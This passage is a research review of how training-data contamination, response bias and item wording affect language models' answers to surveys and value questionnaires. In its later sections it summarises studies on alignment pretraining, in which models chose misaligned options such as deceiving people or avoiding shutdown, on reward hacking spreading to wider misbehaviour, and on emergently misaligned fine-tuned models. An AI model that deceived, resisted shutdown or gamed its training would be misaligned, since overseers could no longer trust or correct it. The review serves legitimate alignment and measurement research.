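Published percentages help a model less when it has to predict a particular person's answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the respondent's answers to 14 others.

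| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 other respondents | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues point out that, without any training on the survey, the best language model, Qwen3.5, reached roughly 90% of the accuracy of a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because always choosing the most common answer already achieves 80% of the random forest's accuracy. Qwen3.5 closed a little under half of the gap between that baseline and the random forest.

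Ku and colleagues call the 14 questions "genuinely unseen", by which they mean that the prompt did not contain the respondent's answers to them. They did not check whether the models' pretraining data included the survey. The survey's data are public, and all three models were released at least a year after the election.

Memorizing the overall results could hardly have helped a model in this case, because the prompt included the distribution of answers in the population. Contamination would help only if the model had memorized individual respondents' records, which is unlikely, or published findings about which opinions go together. The models did best on the question of which party would most improve welfare (67.2% on average), where knowing a person's party helps a lot.

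The target questions were also more familiar to the models than "unseen" suggests, because each was closely related to at least one of the 28 questions. For example, the prompt gave a respondent's trust in some institutions, and the model had to predict their trust in others.

On a scale from independence to unification with China, the central issue in Taiwanese politics, the models averaged only 23.3%, while the random forest reached 56.1%. The models had the national distribution of answers, but this was not enough for them to place each person correctly.

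### What the studies mean by unseen

Claims that a model needs no survey data are similarly ambiguous. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025) advertise predictions "without human data". They had models use demographic details to predict 384 people's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 71% of the time, about as often as a random forest trained on 1% of the survey. The researchers did not train the models on that wave, but its data collection ended in 2022, and the companies that built the models may have trained on it.

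| Study | What the researchers withheld | Could pretraining have included the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | The question's answers, from the fine-tuning data | Yes, except probably those from 2021 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Six questions, when setting the weights | Yes |
| Ku and colleagues | The respondent's answers to 14 questions, from the prompt | Yes, and the prompt gave the overall percentages |
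| Sinacola and colleagues | All survey answers, since they did no training | Yes |

None of the four can establish how well a language model predicts results that are not in its pretraining data, except possibly through Kim and Lee's 2021 questions.

### Models from before and after publication

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) conducted the most direct search for memorized survey results in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They used a survey that asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and what share of people in their country they thought would do so. The models had to predict each country's average guess of that share.

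When the prompt contained only the country's name, the predictions of all four models had almost no correlation with the real values (between −0.12 and 0.10). The correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.67 when the prompt also stated how many people in the country were actually willing to pay. Swapping the country names while keeping the other information made hardly any difference. If the models had been looking up memorized results by country, their predictions should have changed with the names.

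These prompts told the models not to rely on memorized survey results. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore also named the survey and asked the models to recall its figures. Claude's figures were off by 8.0 percentage points on average, no better than when it was given only the country's name.

They then compared models whose training ended before the survey's publication in February 2024 with later ones. They gave all of these models the full set of information about each country, including the real willingness to pay.

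| Model | Results public before its cutoff? | Average error (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | 7.27 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | 5.06 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 8.33 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 5.18 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 6.83 | 0.55 |

The later models all have lower correlations, whereas memorizing the results should have made them do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku does have a smaller error than its predecessor, probably because its predictions stay close to the worldwide average. Guessing the 125-country average of 41.3% for every country would give an error of only 5.4 points.

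That last figure points to a kind of memory that the name-swapping test cannot detect. A model might remember from a headline about the survey that people worldwide think only about four in ten others would pay, but remember no national figures. Its average error would be small and its correlation would be zero. Studies of this kind should therefore report whether the model gets the differences between countries right.

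There is good evidence that models have not memorized the national figures from this survey, but it may not apply to more famous surveys. Powdthavee and Geiger note that the survey's website shows the national values only when a visitor hovers over a map or uses a search form, so those values may never have entered the training data. The results of the General Social Survey, by contrast, appear in many articles and tables.

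### Unpublished experiments and new poll questions

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. For example, some participants might read an argument for a policy while others did not, and the effect would be the difference in support between the two groups. GPT-4 answered as people in each group. Across 476 effects, the differences it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

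Memory of opinion polls would help little here. If GPT-4 has memorized that 60% of Americans support the policy, that shifts its answers for both groups, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the shift. Memory of the experiment's own results could help, but the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. This is one of the better answers to the concern about contamination, though GPT-4's training data may still have included similar experiments. GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, so the high correlation mostly means that it distinguished large effects from small ones.

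The results for new poll questions are less encouraging. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested simulated respondents for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in showing that they can't replace people. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

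We would expect this if the system's accuracy came from published polls. But both of the successful questions are closely tied to party, so a model can predict the answers from a person's politics without polls in its training data. The comparison also exaggerates the difference because it compares two of the best results with the worst one.

In another test, the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025 and put the questions to 2,000 American adults. A language model then predicted the same people's answers from their demographic traits. According to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the simulated answers did not match the human ones on either political or non-political questions. Because the company collected the human answers itself, this design comes much closer to meeting the no-leakage condition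 than a test on an old survey.

But the new questions, like newly written items, may simply be harder. A fair comparison would pair each one with a frequently polled question on the same subject that divides the public about as evenly and whose answers depend as much on party.

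## Whether prior exposure causes the difference in answers

Suppose a model scores 4.5 on a published questionnaire and 4.0 on a new one about the same trait. Memory of the published items could explain the gap, but so could any other difference between the two questionnaires. For example, a model that has memorized nothing can produce the same gap if only the new questionnaire has reverse-keyed items.

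### How response bias imitates contamination

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five inventory and 24 measures of risk-taking. They describe each answer with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b the response bias and ε random noise. The keying k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while response bias shifts both in the same direction.

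On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. If a model has a trait of 4 and a bias of +0.5, its answers, leaving out the noise, are

ordinary item: 3 + (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 4.5

reverse-keyed item: 3 − (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 2.5

Suppose a model's true trait score is 4.0 on a five-point scale, but its tendency to agree raises every answer by 0.5. It then answers 4.5 on ordinary items and 2.5 on reversed items, and the scorer subtracts the reversed answer from 6 to get 3.5. A form with equal numbers of both kinds of item averages 4.0, because the bias cancels out, while a form with only ordinary items averages 4.5. If the published form has no reversed items and the new one is balanced, the score drops by half a point, and a researcher could easily blame contamination.

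More generally, the score is θ + b(1 − 2p), where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. Three of the eight extraversion items in the Big Five Inventory are reverse-keyed, so p is 3/8 and the same model would score 4 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 4.1.

To find out how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias, Meyer and colleagues correlated the average answers to ordinary and reversed items, before flipping the reversed ones. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", so the correlation should be negative. Among 20,993 people, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, which means that models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reversed ones. If ρ is the correlation, the share of variation due to bias is

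(1 + ρ) / 2

This gives 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not rule out contamination. If exposure raised every model's score by the same amount, the correlation would not change. A model that used a memorized scoring key would agree with the ordinary items and disagree with the reversed ones, and the equation would count that as a trait. But response bias in these results is large enough to cause the kind of gap that researchers might attribute to memory.

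A bias toward one end of the scale also makes a model's answers look more consistent than they are. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, but on balanced instruments the correlation was close to zero. This bias could therefore make it look as if a model had stored a coherent set of answers to a published questionnaire without reversed items.

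Larger open-weight models had only slightly less bias than small ones. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias, but still more than the average person.

Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory (0.51 against 0.30 on average). Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because training data probably contains more about personality tests than about risk tests. If they are right, familiarity reduces bias, and a new form could get different scores just because the model handles it less well. But some of the risk instruments use choices between gambles rather than ratings, and this difference in format could also explain the gap.

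Meyer and colleagues did not test a value questionnaire. The PVQ-21 has no reverse-keyed items, so its raw scores contain the full bias, which is why *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) centres them. But centred scores show only which values matter more than others, and centring is useless for an instrument that measures a single attitude, such as racism. When a published form is compared with a new one, both should have the same share of reversed items.

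### Differences in what the items describe

Two forms with the same keying can still differ in how much inner experience their items attribute to the respondent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, one underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. To interpret this dimension, the researchers had three psychology students rate 300 items for properties such as social desirability and how much inner experience they describe. Both properties predicted how an item related to the dimension. The researchers conclude that the dimension partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about having experiences.

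Developers may well train assistants not to present themselves as human. An assistant trained this way could agree with "I help friends in trouble" and disagree with "I ache when a friend is in trouble", although both items are about benevolence. If the first item is published and the second is new, the benevolence score is lower on the new item for a reason unrelated to memory. But this can explain only part of the differences between items, because all six rated properties together accounted for 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension.

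Two inventories that measure the same trait can give different scores even when both have been reworded. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded the items of five personality inventories with GPT-4o to remove contamination. On the reworded versions, GPT-4 scored 3.3 for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory and 2.2 on the IPIP-NEO, another Big Five questionnaire.

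### Two published instruments that disagree

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The vignettes are 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam, which respondents rate by how wrong they are. Both instruments had been public for years. If models answer familiar questionnaires consistently and differ only on new ones, their answers to these two should have agreed.

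Each model completed both instruments in the same conversation, 100 times in each order. After discarding invalid answers, the researchers had 189 runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Within each instrument, the models were often about as consistent as people, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 for GPT-4 on the questionnaire and 0.91 for Claude on the vignettes. (Claude reached only 0.46 on the questionnaire.)

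In people, the questionnaire scores explained 17% to 38% of the variation in the vignette ratings, and the score for each foundation predicted ratings of the matching vignettes. The scores explained at most 6% of the variation in GPT-4 and at most 10% in Claude. Among the models' scores, only GPT-4's loyalty score and Claude's purity score predicted ratings of the matching vignettes.

Nunes and colleagues call the models hypocrites, but their comparison with people is unfair. The human figures come from people with different values, whereas each model's figures come from repeated runs of the same model. If a model had perfectly stable values, its runs would differ only by chance, and its scores on one instrument could not predict its scores on the other. In Claude, purity scores predicted the ratings of every kind of vignette, not just those about purity. This may be response bias, with Claude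 choosing higher numbers throughout some runs than others.

The study is still a useful warning, because a researcher who had written the vignettes last month would have found the same lack of agreement and might have concluded that the questionnaire was contaminated. The two instruments may differ in familiarity, since the questionnaire is better known, but the change from abstract principles to specific cases is a simpler explanation for the disagreement.

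### Matched models with different training data

The best way to find out whether exposure changes answers is to control the exposure. Researchers would train two models in the same way, except that only one model's training data contains the questionnaire, and then give both models the published form and a new one. Suppose the average ratings are as follows:

| Model | Published form | New form |
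|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the published form | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Not exposed | 4.9 | 4.6 |

With only the exposed model, a researcher would see a gap of 0.5 points and might attribute all of it to memory. But the unexposed model has a gap of 0.3 points, so most of the difference comes from the forms themselves. The effect of exposure on the published form alone is

(5.2 − 4.9) − (4.7 − 4.6) = 0.2 points

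The remaining 0.1 is the effect of exposure on the new form. Perhaps the model learned from the questionnaire's published results that assistants rate benevolence highly, and now rates it highly on any questionnaire. Comparing the published and new forms in a single model can't reveal this kind of effect, because exposure that raises both scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Researchers need more than two models to separate the effects of different kinds of exposure. They could train one model on the items alone, another on the items and scoring rules, a third on the items and people's results, and a fourth on the items and earlier models' results. Using invented results would make the test clearer. If some training documents reported that language models rate power above benevolence, and the exposed model then rated power higher, a tendency to give approved answers could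 not explain the change.

The PVQ is a poor choice for such an experiment with an existing model, because the model may already have trained on copies that nobody can now remove. Researchers could write a new questionnaire and choose at random which items to put in the training data. This would be a more direct test than comparing famous and obscure questionnaires, since the included items would differ from the rest only by chance. Researchers would also need to train several copies of each model, because two models can answer differently for reasons other than exposure. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) compares a model with an uncontaminated twin and reports that the two occasionally disagree even on questions that neither trained on.

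Testing this through pretraining need not be prohibitively expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes ten experiments, including one on contamination, that share a single pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Such a run could also test the effect of exposure to a questionnaire.

Searches found no controlled experiment of this kind on a value questionnaire. One may exist, particularly among studies that fine-tune models on people's answers to value surveys.

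Some studies give a value questionnaire to several versions of one model. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-4.1 models before and after fine-tuning them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The versions share the same pretraining, so different exposure to the MFQ-2 cannot explain a change in their answers. Contamination is therefore much less of a problem for comparisons between versions, although fine-tuning could change how much a model relies on what it has memorized. Because exposure doesn't vary between versions, the study can't measure the effect of contamination.

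### What exposure does to exam answers

In an early controlled experiment with ability tests, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on three versions of a corpus: the original, the original plus the text of the test questions, and the original plus the question text, instructions and correct answers.

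| Added to the corpus | Reading comprehension (F1) | Summarizing news (ROUGE-1) | Judging sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 24.8 | 48.3% |
| Text | 9.8 | 26.8 | 54.9% |
| Text and answers | 11.5 | 28.8 | 51.0% |

Higher scores are better on all three tests, and each score is an average over three training runs. Adding the answers helped more than adding the text alone on the first two tests. It helped less on the third, but none of the models had learned much there, since random guessing would score about 50%.

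A blank questionnaire corresponds to the text alone, and a completed one to the text with answers. The first two tests suggest that completed copies matter more, but the text alone also raised scores, so blank copies may not be harmless.

On several tests, scores rose until the corpus contained about ten copies of the test and then declined, sometimes below the scores without contamination. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, which may react differently.

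Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a larger experiment on pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with exam questions, book passages and invented biographies added. The researchers randomly chose how many times each of these texts appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256).

In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the questions raised accuracy on three of the exams. However, the models rarely did better on other questions from the same exams. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding, they did worse on familiar questions in a different format than on unfamiliar questions. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU also failed to answer the originals.

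The last result seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that a Llama 2 model improved greatly on MMLU after training on reworded questions. But they fine-tuned a finished model on the questions 16 times, whereas Wei and colleagues scattered their copies through the pretraining data. A questionnaire on a university website is more like the second case, so rewording it may remove more of the effect of memory than Yang and colleagues' results suggest.

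By contrast, models trained on several paraphrases of a biography could answer new questions about the person. A published finding such as "language models favour universalism" is more like a fact in a biography than an exam question. If a model learns the finding from many articles that word it differently, rewording the questionnaire might not stop the model from using it.

The same number of copies also produced weaker memorization in a larger corpus, and the models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. The number of copies of the PVQ on the web therefore isn't enough to predict how strongly a model has memorized it.

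A design that takes less compute starts with a model that is already trained. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared methods of detecting leaked questions. They selected 600 questions that a model got wrong and that seemed unfamiliar to it, then trained the model on a random 300. Researchers could use the same procedure with 600 new value items, but measure the model's answers to both halves instead of trying to tell which half had leaked.

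### What models learn from descriptions of AI

Some experiments train models on text that describes how AI systems behave. These experiments are more relevant to values than experiments with exams, because published questionnaire results also describe AI behavior, namely how earlier models answered.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text and one from web text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers tested the models on two sets of scenarios. Each scenario had two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each scenario in one set and none for the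 scenarios in the other.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points in the first set and 34 in the second, so almost all of the effect carried over to scenarios that no document described. If a questionnaire's published results affected a model in the same way, a newly written form would show nearly the same effect as the original, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The documents about bad behaviour had a smaller effect, and only on the scenarios they described. A comparison of published and new forms can detect that pattern.

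The two sets of scenarios have a lot in common because both come from writing about AI safety. The model trained on ordinary text was also close to the 50% that random choices would produce, so it may have had no clear tendency. But chance cannot explain a rate of 9%. The models also still differed after instruction tuning and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, with rates of 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on good behaviour.

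Tice and colleagues also measured the models' Big Five traits before instruction tuning and found hardly any difference between them. Training on documents about AI systems that accept being shut down did not make a model noticeably more agreeable or less neurotic. Documents about one kind of behaviour may therefore leave answers to unrelated questionnaires largely unchanged.

Training can also change a model's answers to a questionnaire it was not trained on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The six training sets covered the same events, but each was written from a different belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being capable. The researchers then gave the models a new questionnaire, not used in training, with 96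 situations and six possible replies to each.

On types of question not covered in training, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. None of the 576 replies in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training data, and only 1.7% shared five consecutive words with it. Wording similar to the training text increased the effect, but in one model, answers to the least similar third of items still shifted by 15 points.

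The training also changed the models' behavior. When asked factual questions they could answer, the "incapable" models replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as the "capable" ones. In terms of the earlier argument about premise 5, the training text had changed the models' general tendency, and the questionnaire measured that change.

Wu and colleagues trained the models on beliefs about the self, not values, and mostly had them produce the reactions as their own replies. They also tried putting the same sentences in worksheet examples, which are more like web pages about a questionnaire, and the effect on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22 points to 11. This suggests that completed questionnaires could influence a model even when they appear as textbook examples, but the training was far more concentrated than a few web pages would provide.

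Later training can easily override such influences. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that rate to 13%.

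After that change, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a preference for following rules over profit. A questionnaire about its values would probably not have detected the change in its choices. Published results could likewise influence a model's answers about its values without affecting its behaviour, especially if instruction tuning has since trained it to behave differently.

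When Baines and colleagues replaced examples of models following certain rules with descriptions of models doing so, the training had less effect on those rules. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiment, in which answers usually helped more than text alone. A completed PVQ might therefore influence a model more than a sentence summarizing its results.

A model will not necessarily act on a statement just because the statement is in its training data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score. Models that learn to do this can begin to misbehave in other ways, but training on documents that separated reward hacking from bad behaviour prevented this wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with a similar message, but they did not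 prevent the wider misbehaviour.

### Separating memory from recognition

Comparing matched models can show whether exposure changes answers, but not whether transparent wording does. To test both, researchers can use four sets of items: familiar and transparent, familiar and less transparent, new and transparent, and new and less transparent. Song and colleagues' rewrites changed both familiarity and transparency at once.

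The measure could be how far a model's average for a socially approved value, such as benevolence, lies above people's average on the same items. Using people's answers as the baseline allows for the fact that the four sets may not be equally easy to agree with. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Familiar, transparent | New, transparent | Familiar, less transparent | New, less transparent |
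|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier models' high scores | Large | Small | Large | Small |
| Recognition of the construct | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Recognition, plus a memorized scoring key | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| General tendency | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Response bias, with the same keying in every set | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |

Memory of people's results would pull the scores on both familiar sets towards the human average, so the two sets' scores would differ little. A memorized scoring key matters most for less transparent items, because the model can recognize more transparent ones without it. Response bias and a general tendency predict the same pattern, but the bias cancels out if each set has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items.

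Suppose that a model's averages are above people's by 0.9 points on the familiar transparent items, 0.7 on the new transparent ones, 0.4 on the familiar less transparent ones and 0.3 on the new less transparent ones. The effect of familiarity is the average of the two differences between familiar and new items:

[(0.9 − 0.7) + (0.4 − 0.3)] / 2 = 0.15 points

The effect of transparency is

[(0.9 − 0.4) + (0.7 − 0.3)] / 2 = 0.45 points

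In this example, recognition has three times the effect of memory. A researcher who compared only the first and last sets, as Song and colleagues did, would see a drop of 0.6 points but wouldn't know how much of it came from each.

Existing studies cover three of the four sets, but none covers all three with the same models and measure. Most published questionnaires belong to the first set, including both instruments in Nunes and colleagues' study. Salecha and colleagues compared such items with reworded ones, as did Jung and colleagues. The reworded items are new in wording and usually just as transparent. Tanmay and colleagues wrote dilemmas that are new in content too, but these have no human data. Wu and colleagues' questionnaire also belongs in the second set, because trained raters identified the intended belief for 79.5% of its replies, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.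 Song and colleagues' rewritten items are new and less transparent.

Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias towards desirable answers after rewording the items, while Song and colleagues found less consistency when the items were both reworded and less transparent. These results suggest recognition rather than memory. But the first study measured how desirable the answers were, the second measured how consistent they were, and the two studies used different models, so they cannot replace a single experiment with all four sets.

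Familiar but less transparent items are the hardest to find, because questionnaire writers usually try to be clear. The PVQ-40 item about disliking mess, which counts towards security, is one candidate, but averages over a handful of such items would be very noisy. Researchers could instead write less transparent items, test them on people, and make half of them familiar to one of two matched models by adding them, with their scoring key, to its training data.
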